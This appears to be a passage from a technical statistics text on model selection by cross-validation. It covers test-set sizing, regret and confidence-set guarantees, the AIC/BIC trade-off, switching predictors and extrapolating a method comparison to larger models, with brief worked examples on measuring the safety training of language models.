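One simulation by Zhang and colleagues compares targeted cross-validation with the ordinary kind. A tenth of the cases belong to a subgroup. Inside it, the outcome depends on one variable plus noise. Outside it, the outcome also depends on 100 other variables. The analyst has 800 examples, wants the best predictions for the subgroup, and chooses among three candidates:

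- a simple model with only the first variable, fitted on all the data
- a large model with every variable, fitted on all the data, which is correct both inside and outside the subgroup
- the same simple model fitted only on the subgroup.

Both kinds of cross-validation used 400 examples for training and 400 for testing, and averaged the scores over 100 random splits. Zhang and colleagues then tested the selected models on 5,000 new cases. They repeated the whole procedure 500 times at each of two noise levels, with standard deviations of 25 and 3.

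| | Subgroup error, noise 25 | Overall error, noise 25 | Subgroup error, noise 3 | Overall error, noise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, all data | 62.8 | 1,528.3 | 0.997 | 910.8 |
| Large model, all data | 65.6 | 631.7 | 0.945 | 9.1 |
| Simple model, subgroup only | 63.3 | 1,533.1 | 0.911 | 909.9 |
| Selected by targeted cross-validation | 63.1 | 1,518.0 | 0.914 | 886.6 |
| Selected by ordinary cross-validation | 65.6 | 631.7 | 0.945 | 9.1 |

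The subgroup errors look small because cases outside the subgroup count as zero, so each figure is about a tenth of the average squared error inside the subgroup. Most of that error is noise that no method could predict. At the lower noise level, noise contributes about 0.9 to each subgroup figure. The rest is about 0.014 for targeted cross-validation and 0.045 for ordinary cross-validation, so weighting removed roughly two thirds of the avoidable error. It also made the overall error almost 100 times as high, which is acceptable only if the analyst will never use the model outside the subgroup.

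Which of the two simple models did better depended on the amount of noise. With a lot of noise, the version fitted on all the data did slightly better in the subgroup because it had ten times as many examples. With little noise, it did worse, because other variables influenced the cases outside the subgroup, and this hurt the fit more than the extra examples helped.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the large model's weaker subgroup results to the number of coefficients it has to estimate. Its formula has 201, but the covariances in the simulation make the 100 additional variables exact copies of one another, so the model has far fewer to estimate. This affects their explanation more than the comparison between the two scoring methods, which used the same candidates and data.

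The simulation shows that weighting can change the selection in the intended direction. However, none of the paper's experiments varies the sample size to test whether the selected candidate changes when the best one does. Every data set in this simulation has 800 examples, the other two simulations use 200 examples each, and the one real data set contains 506 observations of Boston house prices.

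## Dividing data between training and comparison

In all their experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained the candidates on half of the data available for selection and compared them on the other half. An even split is simple but not always good. The training size n_1 must be close enough to n that the candidates rank in the same order at both sizes, and the test size n_2 must be large enough to distinguish the difference between the candidates from noise. Because n_1 and n_2 add up to n, increasing one reduces the other.

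### The conflict in the two-curve example

In the earlier example, A has an error of 0.05 + 2/n and B has an error of 20/n, so B is slightly better when trained on 400 examples. Splitting those examples evenly between training and comparison leaves 200 for training, where A has an error of 0.06 and B has 0.10. A would therefore be chosen even if the comparison measured both errors exactly.

Training on 380 examples restores the right order, with errors of 0.0553 for A and 0.0526 for B. But this leaves only 20 test cases, where a gap of about 0.003 amounts to a twentieth of a mistake on average. Suppose, as before, that on 6% of cases one candidate is wrong and the other is right. B then makes fewer mistakes in about 31% of test sets, A makes fewer in about 28%, and the two tie in the rest.

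The next table gives the chance of choosing B for several splits, assuming that each fitted candidate has exactly the error on its curve and that a coin toss settles ties.

| Share of the sample used for training | Chance of choosing B with 400 examples | Chance of choosing B with 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 90% |
| 70% | 26% | 96% |
| 90% | 50% | 89% |
| 95% | 52% | 81% |

With 400 examples, no split does noticeably better than a coin toss. Detecting the gap at 380 training examples with 95% reliability would take roughly 23,000 test cases. With 1,000 examples, B leads at every training size in the table, and training on about 70% of them works best. Training on more than that widens B's lead only slightly, and the extra examples would be more useful as test cases.

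### What the theorem requires of the test set

The main theorem of Zhang and colleagues has two conditions on the test size. Both involve c, the margin by which the worse candidate's loss exceeds the better one's, and S, the largest value of the weight function W_n. As n grows, the theorem requires

(i) n_2 · c² / (S · M⁴) → ∞

(ii) n_2 · c² · q² / S → ∞.

The worse candidate's loss shrinks no faster than q, so a method that learns slowly has a large q. M measures how unevenly a candidate's error is spread over the cases. It can stay near 1 if the error is of similar size everywhere, but it must be large if a few cases account for most of the error. Condition (i) therefore ensures that there are enough test cases to estimate how far each fitted function is from the true one, and condition (ii) ensures that there are enough for the gap between the candidates to exceed the noise in the outcomes.

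The proof starts from the same three-term split of the squared test error as Yang's. Once the squared noise cancels, the difference between the two candidates' totals consists of a signal and a noise term:

1. The squared distances from the true function leave a positive signal. Each test case adds to it, so it grows roughly like n_2 · c · q².
2. The products of the noise and the difference between the fitted functions leave a noise term with mean zero. Positive and negative products partly cancel, so its typical size grows only like √(n_2 · S) · q.
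3. The signal divided by the noise is therefore of order √n_2 · c · q / √S, and the square of this ratio is the expression in condition (ii).

Chebyshev's inequality, which uses a quantity's variance to bound the probability that it is far from its mean, then implies that the probability of a wrong ranking is at most a constant divided by that square. This probability approaches zero if the expression in (ii) grows without limit.

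Suppose every case has a weight of 1, the margin c is 0.1 and the worse candidate's loss is also 0.1. Then c² · q² is 0.0001, and the expression in (ii) reaches 1 only with 10,000 test cases. Halving the margin would quadruple that number. But the conditions describe rates of growth and do not give a sufficient test size for any particular data set.

### When the test set must be much larger

In *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation*, Shao (1993) showed that choosing among linear models can require using almost all of the data for testing. Leave-one-out cross-validation is inconsistent for this task, because its chance of finding the model that predicts best does not tend to 1. Cross-validation becomes consistent if the share of data used for testing tends to 1 as n grows. Shao called this a "somewhat shocking discovery", since leave-one-out tests on only one observation at a time.

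The cause is easiest to see by returning to the two models that Yang compared, which predict zero and the average training outcome. Suppose the true mean is zero, so the first model is right and the second only adds an estimation error. Write T for the average training outcome and U for the average test outcome. Per test case, the second model's squared error exceeds the first's by

T² − 2TU.

T² is the signal, and 2TU is the random error. The wrong model wins when U has the same sign as T and is more than half as large. Typically T is about 1/√n_1 and U about 1/√n_2, in units of the standard deviation of the noise in the data, so the chance of a wrong choice depends only on the ratio of n_1 to n_2. If that noise is normally distributed, we can calculate this chance exactly for one split. For scores averaged over every possible split, a formula in Yang's proof gives the chance when n is large.

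| Share of the sample used for training | Wrong choices with one split | Wrong choices after averaging over all splits |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 15% |
| 50% | 35% | 8% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 6% | Almost none |

Averaging greatly reduces the chance of choosing the wrong method, but adding data at the same split does not, because the signal shrinks as fast as the noise. With an even split, the chance is 8% whether there are a thousand examples or a million. It tends to zero only if the analyst reduces the training share as n grows.

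Yang saw the same pattern in simulations with a linear model, a quadratic model and a smoothing spline (which fits a flexible curve). When the true function was a straight line, larger samples did not improve the selection at any fixed split. When it was slightly curved, larger samples did help, because the linear model was wrong and the spline learned more slowly than the quadratic. When the line had a sharp dip, only the spline could represent it, and cross-validation with repeated splits had little difficulty selecting the spline even with nine tenths of the data used for training.

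### Smaller test sets for slower methods

Two correct linear models are hard to tell apart because both improve quickly, so the difference between them soon becomes very small. The difference stays larger when one method learns slowly. If the slower candidate's loss shrinks like n^(−1/4), Yang's theorem allows any test set that grows faster than √n_1, where n_1 is the training size, provided the errors are not too uneven. His example is a test size of √n · log n, which is about 920 cases out of 10,000 (9%) and about 14,000 out of a million (1.4%). He still recommends an even split for comparisons that involve at least one flexible method of this kind.

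Yang had already found that comparing classifiers does not require putting most of the data in the test set. *Cross Validation for Comparing Multiple Density Estimation Procedures* (Lian, 2007) used likelihood ratios to reach the same conclusion for methods that estimate how data are distributed.

In Lei's formulation, the test size multiplied by the worse candidate's excess error, meaning its average squared distance from the true function, must grow without limit. In V-fold cross-validation, each round tests on n/V examples. If the excess error shrinks like 1/n, as it does for two correct models with a fixed number of coefficients, the product stays roughly constant and the condition fails. No ordinary choice of V fixes this, because even with two folds, each round tests on only half the data. Lei notes that a reversed version, which trains on one fold and tests on all the others, can work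 if the number of folds grows with n. If the excess error shrinks more slowly than 1/n, ordinary V-fold cross-validation with a fixed V is enough.

These milder requirements assume that the worse candidate stays worse by at least a constant proportion. The definition for a changing winner allows the margin to shrink, and the test set may then have to dominate even when both methods learn slowly. In the example of two series estimators that differ by one term, Zhang and colleagues use a margin of n_1^(−1/3)/3 and a loss of order n_1^(−3/8). Condition (ii) then requires n_2 to grow faster than n_1^(17/12), which is about 460,000 when n_1 is 10,000. (Their calculation holds where the extra term's true coefficient is zero, which is the part of the example that needs no correction.)

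Training on a tiny share of the data makes the ranking more likely to reverse between n_1 and n. Lei's earlier *Cross-Validation with Confidence* (2017) calls a vanishing training share undesirable in practice because it fits models on far fewer examples than are available. The problem is worse when the analyst chooses a setting on small training sets and then refits the method on all the data. In the two-curve example, an analyst training on 1% of the sample would favour A until n passed 36,000, although B is better from n = 361 onwards. Shao's remedy is therefore safe only if the ranking at the small training size matches the ranking at n.

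Ding and colleagues warn against using one split for every problem. They report that ten-fold cross-validation often leaves too few test cases for stable selection, and that five folds are often more stable in regressions with many variables. But in a classification experiment that held out between 5% and 95% of the data for testing, smaller test sets gave better accuracy. With 95% held out, the training part was too small to represent the full sample, and the methods could rank differently than they would on all the data.

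### The cross-validation paradox

More data for both training and testing can make it harder to identify the better method. Statisticians call this the cross-validation paradox. Ding and colleagues illustrate it with an analyst who compares two procedures using 20 training examples and 80 test examples, then repeats the comparison after adding 50 examples to each set. The second comparison uses twice as much data but isn't necessarily more accurate.

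When the choice is between the model that predicts zero and the model that predicts the training average, a single split with 20 training examples and 80 test cases selects the wrong model 25% of the time. With 70 training examples and 130 test cases, it does so 31% of the time. If the noise variance is 1, using the training average instead of zero adds an expected squared error of 1/20 in the first split but only 1/70 in the second. The larger test set allows a more precise estimate of this difference, but the gain in precision is too small to make up for the smaller difference.

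Using all 100 new examples for testing instead would have reduced the chance of a wrong choice to 19%, while doubling the sizes to 40 and 160 would have left it at 25%. A wrong choice also affects prediction less as the training set grows.

The paradox does not arise when only one candidate has an error floor, as with A and B at large n. The difference between them then does not shrink to zero, and additional test cases help.

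### The cost of a rare region

The largest weight S appears in both conditions, so a comparison that concentrates on a few cases needs more test data. If only one region matters, the weight inside it is 1 divided by the region's probability. For a region that contains 1% of cases, the weight is 100. The conditions then require about 100 times as many test cases as an unweighted comparison, assuming that c, q and M are the same in both. If the margin were twice as large inside the region, 25 times as many test cases as in the unweighted comparison would be enough.

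When the region that matters most contains about 1% of cases, a random test set of 1,000 includes only about ten of them, and only those ten count in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend moving more data from training to testing in such cases, although this leaves every candidate method with fewer training examples.

A large difference between the candidates can make up for a small test set. Zhang and colleagues studied Boston house prices and wanted good predictions for areas where less than half the housing dated from before 1940, which made up 147 of the 506 observations. They repeated the experiment 500 times, each time setting aside a fifth of the data for the final evaluation and averaging over 100 even splits of the rest. Targeted cross-validation chose the model fitted only on the newer areas every time, while ordinary cross-validation always chose a flexible model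 fitted on all areas. The first model's error in the newer areas was 0.0018, about half the other's 0.0037. Because the region was fairly common and the difference large, this result is weak evidence of how well the method would find a small difference in a region with 1% of the data.

Rare safety failures in AI systems pose a similar problem. Applying the theorem to them is an inference, because it concerns squared error in regression and Zhang and colleagues do not discuss such failures. Suppose researchers compare two ways of training a model to refuse dangerous requests, which make up 1% of all prompts. One version answers 10% of these requests harmfully and the other 20%, and the two fail independently. Ranking the versions correctly 95% of the time would take about 70 dangerous requests, or about 7,000 prompts drawn at random.

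Researchers can avoid most of this cost by collecting or writing dangerous requests directly, as long as these resemble the requests the model will receive in use. They cannot do this for kinds of failure nobody has thought of. In either case, the calculation compares two models at their present size and does not show whether the same training method would rank first on a larger model.

### The best of many noisy scores

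Testing many candidates creates another problem, because the best score is usually partly due to luck. Suppose 150 candidates are equally accurate and their scores contain independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the best score will be about 2.6 standard errors better than that candidate's true accuracy. If every candidate has a true error rate of 0.05 and is scored on its own 2,000 test cases, the standard error is about 0.005, and the winner will appear to have an error rate of about 0.037.

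This bias grows slowly with the number of candidates.

| Equally good candidates | Average advantage of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 150 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The last row is plausible. Rao, Fung and Rosales point out in *On the Dangers of Cross-Validation. An Experimental Evaluation* that cheaper computing lets analysts test thousands or millions of variants on the same data.

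Having many candidates also makes it harder to find one that is truly better. A candidate that is better than a single rival by one standard error gets the better score 76% of the time. Against 149 such rivals, it comes first only about 6% of the time, so a test set large enough to compare two candidates may be too small to compare 150. This is one reason the consistency theorem limits the number of candidates.

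Scoring every candidate on the same test cases also reduces how much the winner's score overstates its performance. If the scores of any two candidates had a correlation of 0.75, the best of 150 equal candidates would look about 1.3 standard errors too good, instead of 2.6 if the scores were independent. The analyst can get an unbiased estimate of the winner's error by scoring it on data that was not used in the selection. However, testing only the winner will not reveal whether a better candidate lost the first comparison by chance.

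## Guarantees weaker than finding the best candidate

Near a crossing point, an analyst can rarely tell which candidate is better. In the two-curve example, A has an error of 0.0557 at 350 examples and B has 0.0571. If on 6% of cases exactly one of them is wrong, as in the earlier calculations, ranking them correctly 95% of the time would take about 80,000 test cases. Yet wrongly choosing B would add only about 1.4 mistakes per thousand predictions. Several weaker guarantees suit this situation better than selection consistency. Some allow a wrong choice as long as it adds little error, and others let the selection procedure return more than one candidate.

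### Small regret

Regret is the extra error from using the chosen candidate instead of the best one. With two candidates, the expected regret is the gap between their errors multiplied by the chance of choosing the worse one. As the gap grows, a wrong choice adds more error but becomes less likely. The next table assumes 300 test cases and the same 6% disagreement.

| Gap between the errors | Chance of choosing the worse candidate | Expected regret |
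|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 47% | 0.0005 |
| 0.005 | 36% | 0.0018 |
| 0.010 | 24% | 0.0024 |
| 0.020 | 8% | 0.0016 |
| 0.030 | 2% | 0.0005 |

Expected regret is highest when the gap is about 0.01, and it never exceeds 0.0024. A cruder limit holds for any two fitted classifiers. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to stray from its mean, the chance of choosing the worse classifier is at most exp(−n_2 · g² / 2), where g is the gap and n_2 is the number of independent test cases. Multiplying by g and taking the least favourable g gives

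expected regret ≤ 0.61 / √n_2.

For 300 test cases this is 0.035. It is much higher than 0.0024 because it allows for classifiers that disagree on every case.

Oracle inequalities extend this reasoning to longer lists and other losses. The oracle is an imaginary analyst who knows the true error of every fitted candidate and picks the lowest. Lei lists the inequalities that van der Vaart, Dudoit and van der Laan proved for cross-validation in 2006 among the early results on estimating risk. For squared loss and bounded outcomes, such an inequality has the form

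expected excess error of the chosen candidate ≤ (1 + δ) × expected excess error of the oracle's choice + C · log(1 + M) / n_2.

Excess error is the error beyond that of the true function, and M is the number of candidates. The analyst can set δ to any positive number, but the constant C grows as δ shrinks.

The inequality holds whether or not one candidate leads, so it applies both at a crossing point and far from one. The number of candidates also matters much less than in the consistency theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which requires that number to stay within a fixed limit. Yang (2008), in *Understanding the Literature on Model Selection and Model Combination*, presents a related bound for predicting quantiles with a weighted average of M candidates. Its extra term is proportional to √(log M), so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies that term by only 1.7.

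The oracle also chooses among candidates fitted on the training part, so the bound does not cover a reversal between n_1 and n. If an analyst splits 600 examples evenly and correctly chooses A at 300 training examples, the regret after refitting on all 600 is 0.020 (0.053 against 0.033), and more test cases would not have reduced it.

### A set that contains the best candidate

An analyst can also report every candidate that the data have not ruled out. For a chosen error level α, such as 5%, the guarantee is

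P( the set contains the best candidate ) ≥ 1 − α,

usually in the limit of large samples. Near a crossing point the set should normally contain both candidates, which correctly shows that the data cannot separate them.

Lei's *Cross-Validation with Confidence* tests, for each candidate, the hypothesis that no rival has a lower error, and keeps the candidate in the set unless the test rejects that hypothesis. Hansen, Lunde and Nason's model confidence set, which comes from econometrics, starts with all the candidates and tests whether they are equally good. If the test rejects equality, the procedure drops the candidate that looks worst and tests the rest again. When several candidates tie for best, the aim is to keep all of them.

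An analyst relying on this guarantee may not get a single answer. Returning the full list of candidates would always satisfy the guarantee, so it is useful only if the procedure also removes clearly worse candidates. An analyst who needs one method must choose from the set on other grounds. Lei reports that taking the simplest model in the set can give consistent selection in linear regression, where ordinary V-fold cross-validation fails to do so.

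The tests also need well-behaved losses, because a few very large errors can dominate an average. *Robust Model Selection with Application in Single-Cell Multiomics Data* (Cai, 2023) avoids this by comparing ranks. Candidate m beats candidate j if m's loss on one random case is more likely than not to be smaller than j's loss on another. This gives the same ranking as the error rates for zero-one loss with random tie-breaking, but the ranking may differ from that of average losses in other settings, because a candidate can usually have the smaller loss and still have the larger average.

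Cai proves that the chance of excluding a candidate that no rival beats is at most α plus several terms that shrink to zero as the number of test cases grows. These terms may shrink slowly, since one is a constant times (log N)^(5/6) / n^(1/6), where n here is the number of test cases and N is the larger of n and the number of rivals. If the constant were 1, this term would still be about 0.9 at a million test cases. The proof therefore does not establish 95% coverage at ordinary sample sizes, though the method may achieve it. The result also treats the fitted models as fixed, so "best" again means best at the training size.

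### A choice within a tolerance

Robert Bechhofer proposed in 1954 that experimenters should state in advance the smallest difference they care about. Gaps below this tolerance, δ, form the indifference zone. His guarantee is

P( choosing the best candidate ) ≥ P\*, whenever the best leads every rival by at least δ,

where P\* is a probability the experimenter sets, such as 95%. Inside the indifference zone the guarantee does not apply. With two candidates this does no harm, because either choice is then within δ of the best. With more candidates, some rivals may be inside the zone and others outside it, so a promise to choose one within δ of the best needs its own proof.

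Bechhofer worked with the means of normal populations with known variances. For two classifiers that disagree on 6% of cases, a similar calculation gives how many test cases are needed for 95% reliability.

| Tolerance | Test cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0.010 | 1,600 |
| 0.005 | 6,500 |
| 0.001 | 162,000 |

The analyst must decide what difference is too small to matter, and that depends on how the method will be used. An error rate that is higher by 0.01 may be acceptable in a film recommender but not in a cancer test.

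### Right eventually or right at every sample size

Selection consistency in its classical form is a pointwise property. It holds for each fixed truth separately:

for every truth P, the probability of a correct choice at n tends to 1.

Uniform consistency is stronger:

the lowest probability of a correct choice at n, over all truths P, tends to 1.

A rule with only the pointwise property becomes reliable for every truth as the sample grows, but the sample size it needs depends on the truth. At any given n, there can still be a truth for which the rule usually fails.

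BIC, the criterion whose penalty grows with log n, behaves this way. In the earlier choice between a model that predicts zero and a larger one that predicts the sample average, now with an unknown true mean and a variance of 1, BIC chooses the larger model if n times the squared average exceeds log n. If the true mean is 0.02, BIC correctly chooses the larger model 15% of the time with 10,000 observations and 99.8% of the time with 100,000. But if the true mean is 0.006, it does so only 7% of the time with 100,000 observations.

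No rule can avoid this, because a mean close enough to zero produces almost the same data as a mean of exactly zero. Bechhofer's tolerance makes a uniform guarantee possible by excluding such cases. The uniform regret bounds also cover these cases, since a wrong choice between nearly equal candidates adds almost no regret.

### The conflict between AIC and BIC

Low regret and consistent selection can conflict. In the example with the unknown mean, AIC chooses the larger model if n times the squared average exceeds 2. This threshold doesn't change with n, so when the true mean is zero, AIC includes the unnecessary mean 16% of the time at any sample size. BIC does so 0.2% of the time at 10,000 observations, and this share tends to zero as n grows. But BIC's stricter threshold also makes it more likely than AIC to leave out a small mean that is not zero.

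*Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?* (Yang, 2005) contains the proof, mentioned in the first section, that the two strengths cannot be combined. The proof concerns each method's worst case, the largest expected error over all the truths under consideration. A method is minimax-rate optimal if no other method's worst case shrinks at a faster rate. AIC has this property for estimating a regression function, but consistent criteria such as BIC do not. Yang also showed that averaging the models with Bayesian weights does not solve the problem.

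Van der Pas and Grünwald (2014), in *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, explain the conflict with an inequality. When the truth lies in the larger of two nested models,

expected squared error ≤ 2 × (expected squared error of the larger model) + P( choosing the simple model ) × (squared distance from the truth to the simple model).

The first part shrinks like 1/n. To keep the rest equally small, a rule must almost always choose the larger model once the truth is slightly outside the simple one. Such a rule will also choose the larger model fairly often when the simple one is true, so it cannot be consistent.

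The next table shows how large the penalty is when estimating the unknown mean. It divides each criterion's worst expected squared error, over all possible means, by the error from always using the sample average. It includes the Hannan-Quinn criterion, whose penalty term grows with log log n. Its constant here is 1.01, just above the level needed for consistency.

| Observations | AIC | Hannan-Quinn | BIC |
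|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 7.7 |

AIC's ratio stays constant, while those of BIC and Hannan-Quinn grow without limit. Yang (2008) shows that if a rule chooses the larger model with probability q when the simple one is true, its worst-case error is at least of order −log(q)/n. Since q falls roughly like 1/√n for BIC and 1/log n for Hannan-Quinn, their worst-case errors are at least of order log(n)/n and log(log n)/n, respectively.

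These figures assume that the least favourable mean changes with n. For any fixed mean other than zero, BIC eventually chooses the larger model and its ratio returns to 1, but an analyst with one data set cannot know whether its sample size is large enough for this. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) offers a partial solution for analysts willing to judge methods by fixed truths. According to the paper, if an analyst can properly distinguish data that follow a model with finitely many parameters from data that do not, choosing between AIC and BIC on that basis is asymptotically efficient in both situations. This is consistent with Yang's theorem, which concerns the worst case at each n.

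A common rule of thumb is to use BIC when the true model has finitely many parameters and AIC when it has infinitely many. Yang (2006) disputes this in a comparison of criteria for simple linear regression. He also found that the standard 5% significance test performed poorly for estimation.

### The catch-up phenomenon

Judging candidates by their whole record can delay the switch to a better one. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2018) call this the catch-up phenomenon in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*. They illustrate it by predicting Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time with two models, one using only the previous character and the other using the previous two. A model that gives the next character probability p has a loss of −log₂ p bits, so the loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and three bits for 1/8.

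The simpler model predicts better for about the first 100,000 characters and builds up a lead of about 40,000 bits. After that the more complex model predicts better, but its total loss does not fall below the simpler model's until about 310,000 characters. Bayesian model averaging weights each model by how well it has predicted all the data so far, so it behaves like the simpler model for about 210,000 characters after that model stops predicting better.

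A similar delay occurs in the two-curve example. Suppose each candidate starts with 100 examples, predicts every new case and then adds it to its training data. By 360 examples, A has made about 10 fewer mistakes than B. B has the lower error from then on, but its total mistakes don't fall below A's until about 885 examples, when each has made about 44. An analyst who used A up to 360 examples and B afterwards would have made about 34.

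### A predictor that can switch

Nobody knows the best time to switch in advance. The switch distribution, which van Erven and colleagues introduced in 2007, averages over the possible times:

1. Consider every plan that uses one model up to some point, then another, and so on.
2. Give each plan a starting weight, with less weight for plans that have more switches.
3. Multiply each weight by the probability that the plan's predictions gave to the data so far.
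4. Predict the next outcome with the weighted average of all the plans.

To select a single model, the analyst adds up the weights of the plans that would use each model now and picks the model with the highest total. The running time is proportional to the number of models times the number of observations, so the computation is practical.

The total loss of this average exceeds that of any plan by at most −log₂ of the plan's starting weight. With weights like those van Erven and colleagues suggest, halved for each extra switch, this limit is about 39 bits for a plan that switches once, after 100,000 characters. In the novel, that switch saves about 40,000 bits. If the best model changes several times, the extra loss grows roughly with the number of changes multiplied by log n, so the method suits rankings that rarely reverse.

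When one of the models is true, selection by the switch distribution is also consistent, under conditions only slightly stronger than the usual Bayesian ones. Consistency requires giving enough starting weight to plans that eventually stop switching. Older algorithms for tracking the best predictor don't do this because their designers usually built them for data sources that change.

Some Bayesians object that catch-up only shows the models or starting weights were bad. If the assumptions behind Bayesian averaging held, the chance of another method beating it by 40,000 bits would be at most 2^(−40,000), so the assumptions must be wrong for this novel. Van Erven and colleagues agree that better models are preferable, but reply that people often have to work with imperfect ones. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a predictor, even if none of the models is true.

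### How switching fits with Yang's theorem

Van Erven and colleagues describe their result as resolving the AIC-BIC dilemma. Despite appearances, this does not formally contradict Yang, who measured errors at design points already in the data, while van Erven and colleagues measured the loss on new outcomes. They conjecture that another difference matters more. They add up the loss over all sample sizes from 1 to n while keeping the truth fixed, whereas Yang looked at the error at one sample size and allowed the worst truth to depend on that sample size.

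The unknown mean shows why the distinction could matter. At 10,000 observations, the worst mean for BIC is about 0.029. The same mean is too small to matter at 100 observations, and BIC detects it almost every time at a million. A fixed mean therefore hurts BIC only over a limited range of sample sizes, which also limits its effect on the total. In Yang's worst case, the mean changes with n, so BIC does badly at every sample size.

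Van der Pas and Grünwald studied the error at a single n for two nested models from a broad class that includes the normal and Bernoulli models. They proved that the worst-case error of selection by switching is at most of order log(log n)/n, which is the same rate as Hannan-Quinn and close to the optimal 1/n. Switching cannot reach 1/n in general, because it is consistent and a version of Yang's theorem holds in their setting, at least when the simple model contains a single distribution. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, describe switching as combining "almost the best of AIC and BIC". For error at one sample size, this is more accurate than calling switching a solution to the dilemma.

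### The guarantees at 350 and 1,000 examples

In the two-curve example, A is better by 0.0014 at 350 examples and B is better by 0.032 at 1,000. Suppose an analyst trains on 70% of the data and tests on the rest, leaving 105 test cases in the smaller sample and 300 in the larger. The figures below use a normal approximation and assume that A and B disagree on 6% of cases.

| | 350 examples | 1,000 examples |
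|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the worse candidate | 16% | 4% |
| Expected regret after refitting on all the data | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| Chance that a 95% set keeps both candidates | 74% | 47% |
| Chance that the set contains the better candidate | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Smallest gap at which the choice is 95% reliable | 0.039 | 0.023 |

The analyst chooses wrongly four times as often at 350 examples as at 1,000, but the expected regret is about six times as high at 1,000. The set is conservative at both sizes. At 1,000 examples it includes A almost half the time, although choosing the candidate with the lower score would be right 96% of the time. At a tolerance of 0.01, either candidate is acceptable at 350 examples, but only B is acceptable at 1,000. Neither sample has the 1,600 test cases needed to guarantee a reliable choice at that tolerance.

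An ideal switching predictor would use A at 350 examples and B at 1,000. A rule that chose the method with fewer total mistakes since 100 examples would do the same, because B's total has fallen below A's by the 1,000th example. At 700 examples, however, this rule would still use A, with an error of 0.053, while the ideal predictor would use B, with an error of 0.029.

None of these methods gives much help to an analyst who has 350 examples but expects to have 1,000 later. A 95% set will probably still contain B, the better candidate at 1,000 examples, but only because there are too few test cases to exclude it. With enough test cases, the set would no longer contain B. In the table below, an unobserved scale means a larger sample. Applying any of these guarantees to a larger model would require further assumptions.

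| Guarantee | What it promises | What it assumes | Does it cover an unobserved scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical selection consistency | For each fixed truth, the chance of choosing the best candidate tends to 1 | One candidate stays better at all large n, and the test set is large enough | Only beyond the last crossing, whose position is unknown |
| Small regret | Expected error close to that of the best candidate at the training size | Independent test cases and bounded losses | No |
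| Candidate set | The set contains the best candidate with probability of at least about 1 − α | Enough test cases for the tests to be accurate | No, and it may exclude a candidate that is better later |
| Tolerance | The best candidate wins with probability of at least P\* if it leads by δ or more | A known or bounded variance and a test set sized for δ | No |
| Switch distribution | Total loss close to that of the best plan with few switches | Predictions made in sequence and scored by log loss | No, it adapts only as new data arrive |

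## Carrying a choice to a larger scale

An analyst who uses a small proxy model to choose a training method for a large target model has no results from the target to check the choice against. Developers can often afford to train the target only once, so they cannot compare methods at that size. The target may be 10 to 1,000 times larger than the proxy, a much wider gap than in ordinary cross-validation, which usually trains on most of the data. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, cite a 67-billion-parameter model whose developers predicted its performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

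Applying the consistency theorems here would mean treating a small model like a small sample, which requires assumptions about how the ranking depends on the number of parameters.

### Identical small-scale results, opposite rankings

Suppose training method P has an error of 0.350 on a small model and 0.280 on a model ten times larger, while method Q has errors of 0.400 and 0.300. Both methods' errors might follow power laws that fall toward zero or power laws that level off at 0.25, and either possibility fits the errors at both tested scales exactly.

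| Model scale | P, no floor | Q, no floor | P, floor of 0.25 | Q, floor of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tested) | 0.350 | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.400 |
| 10 (tested) | 0.280 | 0.300 | 0.280 | 0.300 |
| 100 | 0.224 | 0.225 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| 1,000 | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.253 | 0.256 |

At a scale of 1,000, Q is better if there is no floor and P is better if there is one. Both worlds produce the same data at scales 1 and 10, so a selection rule that uses only those scales chooses P with the same probability p in both. The rule is wrong with probability p if there is no floor and 1 − p if there is one. These probabilities add up to 1, so the rule is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds. More test cases or repeated training runs at scales 1 and 10 would not help.

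Testing at a scale of 100 would distinguish these two worlds, since P's error would be 0.224 in one and 0.259 in the other. But other pairs of worlds match at 1, 10 and 100 and differ at 1,000. The same problem arises whatever the largest tested scale is, unless the analyst can rule out some of the worlds in advance. Every method of extrapolation relies on an assumption that rules some out.

### How large a lead must be

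The simplest such assumption limits how much the lead of one candidate over another can change between the two scales. Suppose candidate A leads candidate B by a measured amount d on the proxy model. Let e be the largest plausible error in that measurement, and D the most by which the true lead can change between the proxy and the target. The true lead on the proxy is then at least d − e, and so

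lead of A on the target ≥ d − e − D.

If d is greater than D + e, A is still better on the target. Otherwise A may be worse, but the regret from choosing it is at most D + e − d.

Suppose researchers compare two kinds of safety training, A and B, by their attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that obtain a harmful answer. On the proxy, A's rate is 6 percentage points lower than B's, with a measurement error of at most 2 points in that difference. If the difference can change by at most 5 points between the proxy and the target, A might be worse than B on the target, but its rate would be at most 1 point higher (6 − 2 − 5 = −1).

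| Largest change in the lead (D) | Result with e = 2 | Result with e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | A is better | A is better |
| 5 points | Regret of at most 1 point | A is better |
| 8 points | Regret of at most 4 points | Regret of at most 2.5 points |
| 20 points | Regret of at most 16 points | Regret of at most 14.5 points |

Reducing e from 2 points to 0.5 takes about 16 times as many measurements, and these must include repeated training runs if the results vary from run to run. The extra precision settles the choice when D is 5 but not when it is 8, because even a 6-point lead measured without error could disappear.

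With more than two candidates, the same reasoning gives a shortlist. If the limits hold for every pair, the best candidate on the target must be within D + e of the leader on the proxy. In the example, the researchers should use a larger model to test B and every other method that scored within 7 points of A.

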